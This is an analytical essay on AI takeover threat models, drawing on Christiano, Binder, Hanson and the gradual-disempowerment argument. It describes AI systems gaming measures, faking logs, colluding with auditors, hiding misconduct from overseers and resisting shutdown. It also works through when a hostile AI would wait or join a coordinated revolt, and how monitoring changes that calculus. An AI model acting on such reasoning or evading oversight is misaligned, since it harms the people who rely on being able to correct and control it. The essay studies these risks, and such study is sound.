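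If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Wartime experience supports this pace. American output of fighter planes was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War and then nearly tripled each year. A synthetic rubber industry grew from almost nothing in four years.

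Even ten million robots a year would be few compared with the human workforce. If each one worked around the clock, it might replace four people on forty-hour weeks, so a year's production would replace 40 million workers. If two billion people do physical work and robot production doubles every year from that level, manufacturers would need between five and six years to build enough robots to replace them all.

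To check whether production could keep doubling that fast, Binder used American input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and records of the equipment each industry holds. Today there is little point in building factories much faster, because nobody would be free to staff them. If robots do the work, the economy can make its own workers, so its growth depends on how quickly its machines can produce copies of themselves and of everything they use up.

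In a simplified model with one product, each unit of equipment makes *a* new units a year, after replacing what wears out, and the economy reinvests a share *s* of this output. Output then doubles every ln 2/(*s* × *a*) years. With *a* = 0.83, output doubles every ten months if all of it is reinvested and every twenty months if people consume half. Binder's full calculation gives a doubling time of roughly a year, well under two years with construction delays, and twenty months if the economy reinvests only half its output.

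Those rates apply to an economy that is already fully automated. Binder finds that today's economy would take several years to double its overall production for the first time, because autonomous robots are few and the machine tools for making more are scarce. He expects robot output to rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, which is somewhat faster than Denain and Rivière expect. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since a $30,000 robot that worked day and night, doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

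Both estimates leave out most of what a very capable AI could contribute. Binder assumes no new technology, and Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. For example, AI could design robots with simple grippers instead of elaborate hands, which would need far fewer scarce parts. It could also find suppliers and direct human builders. It probably couldn't do as much about the months it takes to build a factory and get its machines working, so intelligence should shorten the delay but not remove it.

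### Why a hostile AI might wait

Until robots can do the physical work, AI systems depend on people. An AI that wiped out humanity before then would lose its electricity once the first serious faults went unrepaired, and it could not replace worn-out chips. Denain and Rivière estimate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories. An influence-seeking system that needed those robots would have good reason to keep cooperating with people until it had them.

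This dependence could last even after most tasks are automated. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers from all the other tasks could move to those, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. AI would then be doing 95% of the tasks but would still need nearly every human worker. An economy can therefore meet the definition of wide deployment long before its AI systems could survive without people.

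Waiting also has risks for the AI. Suppose a takeover has a 60% chance of success now and a 90% chance once robots can maintain the power grid and the chip factories. The AI does better by waiting only if its chance of being discovered or replaced in the meantime is below one third. Good monitoring makes waiting riskier, so it could push a hostile AI to act earlier. A developer that replaces its models every few months gives each one a similar incentive.

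An AI could take control without getting rid of anyone. It might pay engineers to keep the power stations running, or threaten them, or give orders through a government it had already captured. People would then be alive and employed but no longer in control. The shortage of robots is therefore a better reason to expect people to survive the early years of human-level AI than to expect them to stay in charge.

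In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an AI safety workshop, Christiano described how this dependence could reverse. He thought people would probably have been all right if every deep-learning system in the world had turned against them at the time. The catastrophe he considers most likely comes later, when AI runs factories and data centres, fights wars, and does most of the monitoring of other AI. If all those systems wanted to disempower humanity, he thinks they would quite likely succeed. He thinks this holds even in his optimistic futures, where the systems wouldn't want to.

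### Three years, several years or decades

Davidson, Binder, and Narayanan and Kapoor seem to disagree enormously about speed, but much of the difference comes from what they are timing.

| Work | From | To | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI able to do all of them | More computing power and better algorithms are enough; delays in adoption left out of the model | About 3 years, with a 10% chance of under 4 months and a 10% chance of over 20 years |
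| Binder | AGI | Physical output has doubled | 2017 production methods, no new technology | Several years, then roughly a year per doubling |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | No fixed starting point | AI has transformed the economy and society | Adoption has speed limits that better AI doesn't remove | Decades |

Davidson's model measures AI progress by the growth of "effective compute", which is the money spent on the largest training run multiplied by the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of the algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In his simplest calculation, human effort alone raises effective compute tenfold every two years, so closing the gap takes eight years.

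Modelling human investment more carefully lengthens this to about twelve years. When AI starts to automate part of the research and the wider economy, the time falls to about five years. Davidson ran the model many times with different plausible inputs, and the median was about three years, partly because AI research may be automated before other work.

His model therefore ends roughly when AI reaches human level, so the three years do not measure the time from human-level AI to wide deployment. He counts a task as one that AI can "readily" do if firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year of making it a priority. A firm with other priorities could take much longer. He also thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, some AI could very likely disempower humanity if it wanted to, so a takeover would not have to wait for adoption.

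Binder's account starts roughly where Davidson's ends. Binder calls a few years of adoption a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for dating the industrial explosion, but not for estimating the time from human-level AI to takeover. That interval starts when human-level AI arrives, so uncertainty about the arrival date doesn't matter, and a few years of adoption might be most of the interval.

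Binder disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether firms will treat AI as a tool or hire it as a worker. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay describes AI that is far more advanced than today's but that people still supervise, partly because they choose to and partly because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They reject superintelligence as usually conceived, and decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. Their forecast that automation will take decades depends on these premises. If AI became reliable enough to work unsupervised, much of the friction inside firms would disappear, but the legal delays would remain.

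By November 2026 the position's emphasis had shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and say they take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. They still expect the pace to depend more on human and organisational change than on progress in AI's abilities. They set out this view in four theses, without mentioning decades or any other number of years.

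The evidence for a delay of at least several years is strongest for physical production, because even Binder, who expects explosive growth, finds that the first doubling takes that long. Automating office work seems unlikely to take decades once AI is truly at human level, since AI could do the most there to organise its own adoption. Automating hospitals, courts and other heavily regulated services could well take decades.

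### From $68 billion to $10 trillion

Revenue gives a rough idea of how quickly AI could spread through the economy. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the November 2026 Fortune report *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a rate of $68 billion a year. When Davidson was writing in 2023, estimates of the entire AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion.

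Davidson puts the value of automating 20% of cognitive tasks at $10 trillion a year. World output is about $100 trillion, about half of it pays for human labour, and a fifth of that half is $10 trillion. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow 147-fold, or about 7.2 doublings, to reach that figure.

| Pace of growth | Time from $68 billion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|
| One doubling a year | About 7 years |
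| 47% a quarter, as in the third quarter of 2026 | About 3 years |
| Twelvefold a year, as over the past year | About 2 years |

Christiano similarly said in his talk that with a doubling every year, it doesn't take that long to go from billions of dollars to trillions. Going from one billion to one trillion takes about ten doublings, so it could take a decade at that rate.

None of these growth rates is likely to hold until revenue reaches the target. Anthropic's quarterly growth had already fallen from about 144% to 47%. If the rate kept shrinking by a tenth each quarter, to 42%, then 38% and so on, revenue would level off at about $3 trillion a year, short of the target. Growth on this scale would also run into the limits on chips and electricity, and one company would have to earn the equivalent of a tenth of today's world output.

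Even an accurate forecast of AI revenue would be a poor guide to how much control people will lose to AI. Competition can lower the price of AI while AI does a growing share of the work, so AI could run much of the economy without bringing in much money. Revenue also excludes the AI that an AI company uses internally, including to help build its next model. And a customer can spend heavily on AI while people still make all the decisions. A defence ministry that lets AI decide which warnings reach its generals would hand over far more power than an advertising agency that spends a hundred times as much on AI.

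## Two ways an AI-run economy could slip out of human control

A general who sees only the warnings that an AI passes on can't easily find out which ones it held back. Both of Christiano's accounts in *What failure looks like* start from this kind of dependence. The first describes a drift towards misleading measures, and the second describes a late revolt by influence-seeking systems. He developed the first in a 2021 short story and the second in his February 2023 workshop talk.

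### Reported crime, step by step

People can train an AI by trial and error on any goal whose results they can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if the campaign wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, it can't quickly measure which message was best, so somebody has to understand why a piece of advice is good. AI widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't, because it can try far more strategies than people can.

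*What failure looks like* includes reported crime among its measures. The essay describes where the process starts and ends, so this example uses an invented city and figures to show the steps between. The city has 10,000 crimes a year, and victims report half of them. The police train an AI system to reduce the 5,000 reports. At first the system reduces crime itself, as everyone hoped, for instance by sending patrols to the streets where burglars are active. Crimes fall to 8,000 a year and reports to 4,000.

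Once the easy gains run out, a longer reporting form would still lower the figure, as would officers who persuade victims that complaining is pointless. Suppose these methods cut the share of crimes that victims report to 30%, while crime creeps back up to 9,000. The police now receive 2,700 reports. Reported crime has fallen by 46% since they bought the system, but actual crime has fallen by only 10% and is rising again. This can happen even if the AI has no wish to deceive, because training keeps whatever lowers the number.

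People can still correct the problem at this stage. The city surveys residents about crimes they never reported, discovers the gap, and retrains the system on the survey results. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while, and his 2021 story has several. After an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, people penalise fraud that they discover later. After a factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter that brought in no revenue, they use corrected accounts. After drones in a war game let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the communications that would have revealed it, people check on the city by satellite. The AI systems learn to avoid anything that would look suspicious a year later.

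But the survey becomes a target too. The police system would score well if frightened residents told interviewers that they felt safe. So the city installs cameras, and then devices to check that nobody has tampered with the cameras. These soon produce millions of hours of video, and only AI can watch it all. The city has to train that AI on something measurable as well, such as whether later inspections confirm its findings, and more AI carries out the inspections. Correcting the measures has become too complicated for people, so the city leaves that to AI too, trained by trial and error to meet a measurable goal.

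The events behind the figures also get harder to follow. In the 2021 story, drones become so hard to trace that every city needs automated defences against theft, kidnapping and extortion. New rules make it possible to hold somebody responsible for each attack, and the rules seem to work, though nobody understands them or the surveillance they rely on. To find out whether a factory is making widgets or weapons, people have to ask an AI that was rewarded in training for making sure no trouble was ever reported.

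Eventually, with no clear turning point, the police keep their figures low by hiding their failures and by manipulating and coercing citizens. A mayor who suspected the truth would have to rely on AI to investigate, draft a reform and carry it out. In an interview with Filan (2021), who hosts the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano compared people in this position to someone who is rich on paper but whose instructions have no effect, and who can't find out what is happening or whom to hold accountable.

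### Why people might go along with it

In his 2023 talk, Christiano explained why sensible people would rely on results they couldn't explain. If nobody understands a field well enough to judge an AI's reasoning, the practical thing is to do what it suggests and see what happens. This isn't necessarily bad. Christiano doesn't know how an Amazon warehouse works, but he trusts that somebody had reasons for setting it up the way they did. In the future he describes, AIs would be almost the only ones who understand the details.

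Stopping would also mean giving up a lot. For quite some time in the 2021 story, people could still shut down the new factories while experts worked out what they were for. But any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems could show it accurate forecasts of this. Meanwhile, people have beautiful new homes, better health and better products. AI has also learned to make things look prosperous, so voters would see few signs that anything was wrong.

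The same story has plenty of warnings. People train AI watchdogs to look for danger, and for a while the watchdogs find real problems, which people fix. But an AI trained to find frightening stories can always find one. When people investigate, some AI auditors tell them there is no problem, while more sceptical ones insist there is one but can't explain it. Eventually people can't check any of these answers, and they stop listening.

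People could offer an AI inspector a large reward for exposing the other inspectors, but Christiano argues that this works only while the inspector can give an explanation that people understand. It could fail if the danger lay in, say, how thousands of AI-designed computer systems would interact. This seems to me the weakest step in the story. AI would have to be able to corrupt nearly every sensor on Earth while no AI could make the danger clear to a human, even though people could train AI to explain things. Christiano regards the story as pessimistic in this respect. It has a harder alignment problem and a worse outcome than he expects, but also a more competent society.

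History gives some reason for optimism too. Governments and firms have relied more and more on statistics since the industrial revolution, and life has mostly improved, so imperfect measures are usually worth having. But throughout that time, people could check the statistics against what they described. A police chief who doubted the burglary figures could knock on doors and ask. Christiano's story depends on people losing that ability, so a society that kept enough independent inspectors might never reach the later steps.

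If it did reach them, the end could be abrupt. In the 2021 story, machines take over or destroy the sensors too fast for anyone to notice, seize the data centres, and replace the incoming data with data that always shows good news. They stop or kill the humans who try to intervene. In comments under his 2019 essay, Christiano said that even the drift beforehand could look pretty brief to an onlooker, with robots taking over perhaps a year or so afterwards. Every AI in the 2021 story is misaligned, because it cares about how things will look to people, not about what they want. The story therefore differs from gradual disempowerment, which doesn't need misaligned AI.

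### Systems that behave well for now

The revolt in Christiano's other account requires AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce such systems because, as his 2022 list notes, they would also score well. Even an AI that wanted only to fill the world with paperclips would do its job well so that people would deploy it and not change its goals.

Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. One concern is that a great many goals give an AI a reason to seek influence, and only a few are the goal its developers had in mind. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. This only partly reassures Christiano, because once the AI is that clever, a slightly stronger drive for influence could improve its score as much as a slightly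 better grasp of the task would. In 2019 he thought influence-seeking systems would very plausibly appear by default. In the 2023 talk he put the chance of the failures he was describing at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely.

An AI that cares only about its score could also end up taking control from people. It might begin by flattering the people who rate it. When they become more careful, it could write software that fools their tests, then fake the error logs, then tamper with a server so that nobody can find out what went wrong. Most of these tricks are mistakes even for an AI that only wants a high score, because people are likely to find out eventually and lower it. Disempowering humanity is the exception, because nobody could lower the score afterward.

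It would be hard to weed such systems out. If people give more responsibility to AI that seems honest and straightforward, seeming so becomes the best way to gain influence. A good inspector has to understand things that the system it inspects doesn't. Once AI can outthink people, the inspectors have to be AI too, and they may have similar flaws if developers trained them by similar methods.

One rebellious system in such a world wouldn't be very dangerous, since other systems could oppose it or alert people. Christiano expects some early failures like this, such as an automated company that runs off with its investors' money or a law-enforcement system that seizes resources to avoid being switched off. A correlated failure would be much worse, because the systems people rely on to stop a rebellious one would also rebel.

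### When joining a revolt pays

A simple game shows why many systems might change their behaviour at once. An AI system gets a payoff of zero if it carries on as normal. If it joins a revolt that succeeds, it gains *b*. If the revolt fails, people retrain or delete the system, and it loses *c*. When the probability of success is *p*, the average payoff from joining is *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is above zero when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If the loss *c* is three times the gain *b*, the system should join only if it thinks the revolt has more than a 75% chance of success.

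That chance depends on what the other systems do. Suppose it equals the share of systems that join. If every system expects the rest to stay loyal, joining looks hopeless and they all stay loyal, but if every system expects the rest to revolt, success looks certain and they all revolt. Christiano described these two equilibria in his talk. The systems could have the same goals in both, and only their expectations about one another would differ.

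Bank runs work in a similar way. Depositors leave their money in the bank while they expect others to do the same, and rush to withdraw it when they stop expecting that. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the economist Thomas Schelling considered examples including bank runs and political revolutions, and his main finding was that such situations can have several equilibria.

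A war could lead AI systems that had been loyal to revolt. People would have more trouble noticing sabotage and would respond more slowly, so a revolt of a given size would be more likely to succeed. The invented figures below keep the 75% threshold and change only how vulnerable people are.

| Situation | Chance of success if a share *x* of systems joins | Share a system must expect to join before it does |
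|---|---|---|
| AI does little critical work | *x*/2 | No share is large enough |
| AI does most critical work, in peacetime | *x* | More than 75% |
| AI does most critical work, during a war | 1.5*x*, up to certainty | More than 50% |
| AI could easily overpower people | 5*x*, up to certainty | More than 15% |

Loyalty is still an equilibrium in the bottom row, but a fragile one, because a system would join a takeover if it expected about one in six of the others to join. Christiano describes a cascade that begins when a few systems think a takeover will probably succeed and start to act strangely. The world becomes harder to manage, other systems conclude that people are losing control, and they join in. The systems might also tell each other that it is time to act, as human conspirators would.

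*What failure looks like* also describes how failures could spread without any system deciding to rebel. AI systems become less reliable in conditions unlike those in training. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them malfunction, which makes conditions stranger for the rest, and frightened people make mistakes too. Christiano thinks this would differ from an ordinary disaster because people would afterwards face many capable influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't get rid of.

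The game may exaggerate the danger in one respect, because an AI might benefit from a revolt without taking part. Suppose that joining a successful revolt is worth 10, staying out while others succeed is worth 8, and joining a failed one is worth −3. Joining a successful revolt then adds only 2 to what the AI would get by staying out, so it would join only if the chance of success were above 3/5, or 60%. If staying out of a successful revolt were worth nothing, the threshold would be 3/13, or 23%. Many human uprisings have failed to start because people could benefit without joining.

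Copies of the same AI might find it easier to act together than people do, because each copy can expect the others to reason as it does. A human conspirator has to guess whether the others will lose their nerve. Even so, people sometimes act together without a binding agreement, as when many Chinese military commanders made themselves warlords at around the same time after the central government weakened in the 1910s. Powerful AI systems would have more to lose from chaos than weak ones, which gives them a reason to help keep order unless they expect to end up with more than they had before.

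### One missing rioter

Real AI systems would differ in how much they stood to gain or lose. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) examines how such differences affect a crowd. Each person in its model has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. At that point the benefits of joining start to exceed the costs, so the threshold plays the same role as *c*/(*b* + *c*) in the game.

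He imagined 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person at 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person at 1 to join in, the two of them are enough for the person at 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person at 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first window would still break, but nobody would be willing to be the second rioter, and the riot would end there.

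Newspapers would describe a mob of radicals in one case and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the other, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what a group does. Years without an AI revolt would therefore be weak evidence of loyalty. If each of a hundred systems would revolt as soon as one other did, they would look just like a hundred loyal systems as long as none revolted first.

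Relying on a gap in the thresholds for safety would be unwise, however. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, reran Granovetter's model with people who occasionally join too early or hold back too long. With an average error rate of only 3%, the outcome depended much less on whether one particular threshold was missing. By their formula, each of the two people waiting for a second rioter would have a 45% chance of joining in any round with only one rioter, so the gap would probably close within a few rounds.

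Macy and Evtushenko also found that these errors can set off a cascade in a group with too few instigators, and that the effects of randomness grow with the size of the group. An economy with billions of AI systems, some malfunctioning every day, would have many accidental instigators. During the period when a revolt would still fail, these accidents could help people, because they would catch the system that moved too early and learn something about the others.

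As another invented example, suppose AI's share of critical work starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a year, and a revolt by every system would have that same percentage chance of success. If each system would join only with a chance above 75%, a revolt doesn't make sense for the first seven and a half years, whatever the systems' goals. After that, it would make sense if they all joined, but they might still wait, perhaps for years, for a war or a major blackout before starting a revolt that could be over in days.

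Someone who had watched only for signs of rebellion might have seen nothing in all that time. A long takeover interval therefore doesn't necessarily give people a long warning, because most of it could pass before any AI system misbehaved. People would get an earlier warning by measuring their dependence on AI, for example by testing whether they could still run a power grid or move troops without it. But the test would show only that a revolt might succeed, not whether any system would attempt one.

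### Hanson and the twelve-year-old king

Robin Hanson objected that Christiano was describing an ordinary problem on an implausible scale. Economists have studied for decades what happens when one person (the principal) pays another (the agent) to do a job. The agent usually knows things the principal doesn't, and can use that knowledge to collect extra pay, known as agency rents, or to do worse work than promised.

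In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), Hanson argued that these losses should grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI lets people do twice as much, they might lose twice as much to their agents and still be much better off. He knew of no research suggesting that more intelligent agents would leave their principals worse off overall, let alone ruined. In economic models, agents are usually perfectly rational, and the rents they collect are typically modest.

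Hanson asked readers to picture a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, choosing people to manage a kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do worse with more capable managers. Edward V became king of England at twelve, in 1483, and within three months the uncle who was supposed to protect him had taken the throne. One case doesn't refute a claim about averages. But the uncle used his position to replace the king he served, not to overcharge him for governing England, so his gain wasn't an agency rent in any useful sense.

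Christiano answers Hanson in a similar way. He doesn't think agency rents have to be unusually large, and he thinks people would probably be richer with AI than without it. He compares this to China's growth, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. He worries that rents would make AI systems collectively powerful, and that they would later use this power against people or to shape a future that people don't want. Agency models estimate how much an agent can take from the job, but they don't predict how it will use what it takes.

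Even so, small rents matter only if they accumulate. If AI systems keep 10% of all income and save at the same rate as people, they will end up with about 10% of the wealth. But if they save everything while people save a fifth of their income, AI saves 10 out of every 100 units of income and people save 18. AI would then get about 36% of the new wealth, even before earning a return on its savings. For a system that can't legally own anything, "savings" might mean hidden computing time or officials who depend on its advice. Hanson is right that skimming alone needn't ruin anyone, and Christiano's reply works only if AI can keep what it skims.

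The research Hanson cites also partly supports Christiano. Hanson lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden information and actions, noisy results, and agents who can easily coordinate. All of these would hold if AI ran most of the economy and did most of the monitoring. This is a reason to expect larger losses than usual, but it doesn't prove they would be catastrophic.

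Agency models also generally assume that somebody can enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* (2019) that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. In the coordination game, people can enforce every contract for as long as a revolt would fail, so they have no enforcement problem that would lead them to stop using AI. Once a revolt could succeed, all the contracts become unenforceable at about the same time.

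Hanson's objection is therefore stronger against the drift towards false reports than against the revolt. Customers can abandon a company whose products harm them, and voters can replace a police chief they distrust, so false reports should do limited damage as long as people have other ways to find out the truth. A revolt would remove the courts and competitors that keep ordinary losses small. Hanson also said it was too early to work on the problem, comparing it to worrying about cars in the year 1000, but this is less plausible in 2026 than it was in 2019.

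### Would small failures be enough of a lesson?

Filan raised another common objection, that AI presumably won't go straight from harmless to catastrophic, so people should see it become "moderately naughty" first and have time to fix it. Christiano agreed that people would fix the problems they saw. He asked Filan to imagine an employee who cares only about getting a good performance review. The employee can fake a week's figures if the boss reviews each week separately, but stops if the boss also penalises anything that looks suspicious over the following month, because the boss would find out in time.

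Longer reviews work on every problem that anyone has observed, but not on misconduct that is more elaborate, or takes longer to come to light, than anything that has happened before. An employee whose review covers three years can still cheat by making sure that the boss never finds out, or finds out too late to change the review. It would be hard to say in any given year how likely this was.

A company could therefore point to years of successful repairs and reasonably argue for carrying on. Its critics might be able to describe the danger but not say how to fix it. Christiano thinks this would badly weaken their case, because "be scared and do less" asks companies to give up a lot, and every company can answer that a less careful rival would take its place. *What failure looks like* adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see the medium-sized one that would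 have persuaded them to act.

The repairs could make matters worse. Suppose an AI disables a server to hide a mistake, and its developers find out and give it a low score. Training might then produce an AI that doesn't do such things, or one that does them only when nobody will be able to lower its score. Either would avoid the low score, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce. He feared that AI systems would learn that if they were going to do something bad, it had "got to be bigger".

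Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 AI systems cheat carelessly and another 20 cheat only when they are sure to get away with it. Developers punish all the cheating they can see. If half of the careless systems become honest and the other half become careful, the number of careful cheats rises from 20 to 60. If all 80 become honest, it stays at 20. In both cases, the developers see cheating fall from 80 systems to none. To tell these outcomes apart, they would need other evidence, such as tests they never use in training or ways to examine how an AI reaches its decisions.

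Christiano's reply shows that a clean record is weaker evidence than it seems, but correction could still work. He also assumes that AI systems can become careful without making many revealing mistakes. An AI that is still learning when it can get away with something will sometimes misjudge, and a failed attempt to seize a data centre would alarm people much more than a faked log.

Some systems might not wait for a large opportunity. Christiano suggested that an AI might aim only to control its own computer for thirty seconds. This would lead to strange, local failures that people could learn a lot from, as long as developers didn't train the behaviour away. A developer who kept some of these failures out of the training data would have slightly less reliable systems but a better idea of their goals.

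Christiano expected that if the problem was real, researchers would very likely be able to demonstrate it convincingly in the laboratory. He also expected some failures outside the laboratory, and developers have since recorded a number of them. He was less confident that people would draw the right conclusion. The meaning would be obvious if AI systems took over a country, but he would be surprised if that happened first. An AI wrecking a server would be harder to interpret. He thought people would go on using chatbots even if one threatened to kill a user's family over a bad rating.

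## How institutions could stop needing people

Both of Christiano's accounts depend on AI systems whose goals differ from what people want. Kulveit and colleagues drop that assumption in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which came out in January 2025. They brought the argument to the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, in *Position* (2025). It has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large systems serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
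2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI could chase those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies buy political influence.
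6. If enough of them go wrong together, people end up disempowered, possibly to the point where they can't keep themselves alive.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. Few people would deny that companies lobby or that some industries profit from harm. But if people could keep control by voting and owning things after nobody needed their work, the last step wouldn't follow.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the last step, permanent disempowerment, requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. By contrast, people often hand decisions to doctors and pension funds but can usually take them back.

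### What people get for being useful

Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work, taxes, spending or obedience. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's schooling, and the child later earns enough to pay an extra $300,000 in tax. A finance minister who didn't care about children would still fund the schooling. If AI does the work the child would have trained for, the extra tax disappears, and the funding continues only if somebody in power wants it for another reason.

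Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this dependence because they have never seen a society without it. Elections make it visible, but even a dictator needs farmers, soldiers and clerks. Co-author David Duvenaud told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in an interview published in January 2026, that life can only get so bad while the government needs you. Even if he is right, life can still get very bad. Duvenaud himself mentions Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of the population in under four years while relying on the rest to grow rice.

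*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on how AI would change the incentives of the powerful, gives three reasons why states came to treat people better over the past few centuries. Enlightenment ideas spread, societies became rich enough to help the poor, and governments benefited from having free and educated citizens. AI should make societies even richer, and nobody knows how it will affect Enlightenment ideas, but it would remove the benefit governments get from having free and educated citizens.

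It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, because rights, wealth and the demand for skilled workers mostly grew together. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after two generations. Duvenaud repeats an account of eighteenth-century Prussia, whose rulers began schooling ordinary people because armies with muskets beat armies of knights and badly armed peasants. The elites disliked the idea but couldn't risk losing wars. These cases are decent evidence that a state's need for people can lead it to invest in them, but weaker evidence that it would stop once the need had gone, since by then it would also have voters, courts and habits that could keep the investment going.

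### Wages, then spending

American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Most people earn the money they spend by working. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know what to add up. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over the rest as well, leaving workers no other jobs to move to.

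Wages could rise for a while first. While AI does only some tasks, firms still need people for the others, and those tasks become more valuable as the automated ones get cheaper. In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before AI can do everything. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a much smaller change in the European Union, in which AI takes over a further 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services. Wages rise, even though workers' share of income falls. Several good years for workers would therefore be consistent with both the pessimistic and optimistic accounts.

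Drago and Laine describe how firms might shed people. In their example, an AI that costs $10,000 a year does a junior employee's work faster and better. At first, most firms hire fewer graduates rather than sack anyone. The next recession gives them an excuse for layoffs, and later systems replace managers, until a few companies run without any human employees. Drago and Laine call this last stage speculative and accept that unions, regulators and sceptical bosses could slow the whole process. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for a job years before AI can do it, which leaves employers with fewer good human applicants when they choose between people and AI.

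Duvenaud argues that people can be more trouble to employ than they are worth, just as employers wouldn't want to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. He grants in principle the objection many economists would raise, that there is always more work to do, so people could find jobs at some wage. But in surgery or air safety, letting a person do the work might come to look reckless. His argument is convincing where human mistakes have serious consequences, and less so where customers want a person. Even then, Drago and Laine think a strong preference for human teachers wouldn't save teaching jobs, because governments would have less reason to fund schools.

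People could start to lose influence before AI can work alone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), workers will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. If the people in those teams let the AI settle questions of value, and the teams still win because they are faster, a growing share of important work would reflect values that the people doing it don't hold, even though a person approved all of it.

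Once wages fall, people also have less influence as customers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them. Output then grows tenfold, to 1,000, while people's spending doubles, to 140. Everyone is twice as well off, but people now buy only 14% of what the economy makes. The rest might be power stations and data centres that automated companies sell to one another, or whatever governments and a few very rich owners want. Drago and Laine give colonies on Mars as an example. An engineer or an AI choosing between making better wheelchairs and making better chips would find most of the money in chips.

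Heavy investment doesn't yet mean people have lost control. Economies that grow fast always invest a lot, and one of the main objections to the argument is that the people who own the companies might still decide what the investment is for.

### Firms that trade only with each other

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described an economy like this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his story, software learns to run companies better than managers do, and firms that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade with one another. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave on very generous terms.

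For a long time people like the results. The companies sell them excellent goods at very low prices, so nobody can prove harm in court. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and countries that regulate strictly lose business to countries that don't. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing goals other than serving people, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or ruin the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

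Critch wrote several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and in a third the banks automate themselves instead of being left behind. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes companies to produce faster with fewer people. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member. For the same reason, fixing or closing one company would do little good.

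The production web is the clearest forerunner of the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment*, but it also assumes an ordinary alignment problem, in which the companies pursue goals that came out of their training and that nobody fully understands. Kulveit and colleagues think competition would be enough to disempower people without such a problem. Their account is harder to dismiss as an engineering failure, but they have to explain why owners with obedient AI would let their companies ruin the farmland.

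### Culture that no longer needs people

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as evolving. Stories, customs and beliefs compete, and the ones people pass on survive. Some spread because they are useful, like recipes, and others because they exploit people's weaknesses. But a belief that ruined everyone who held it has usually died out with them. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected both violence and sex, although a crusade against them also contributed to their disappearance. If AI systems can write, recommend and repeat ideas to each other, a belief could keep spreading after ruining the people who held it.

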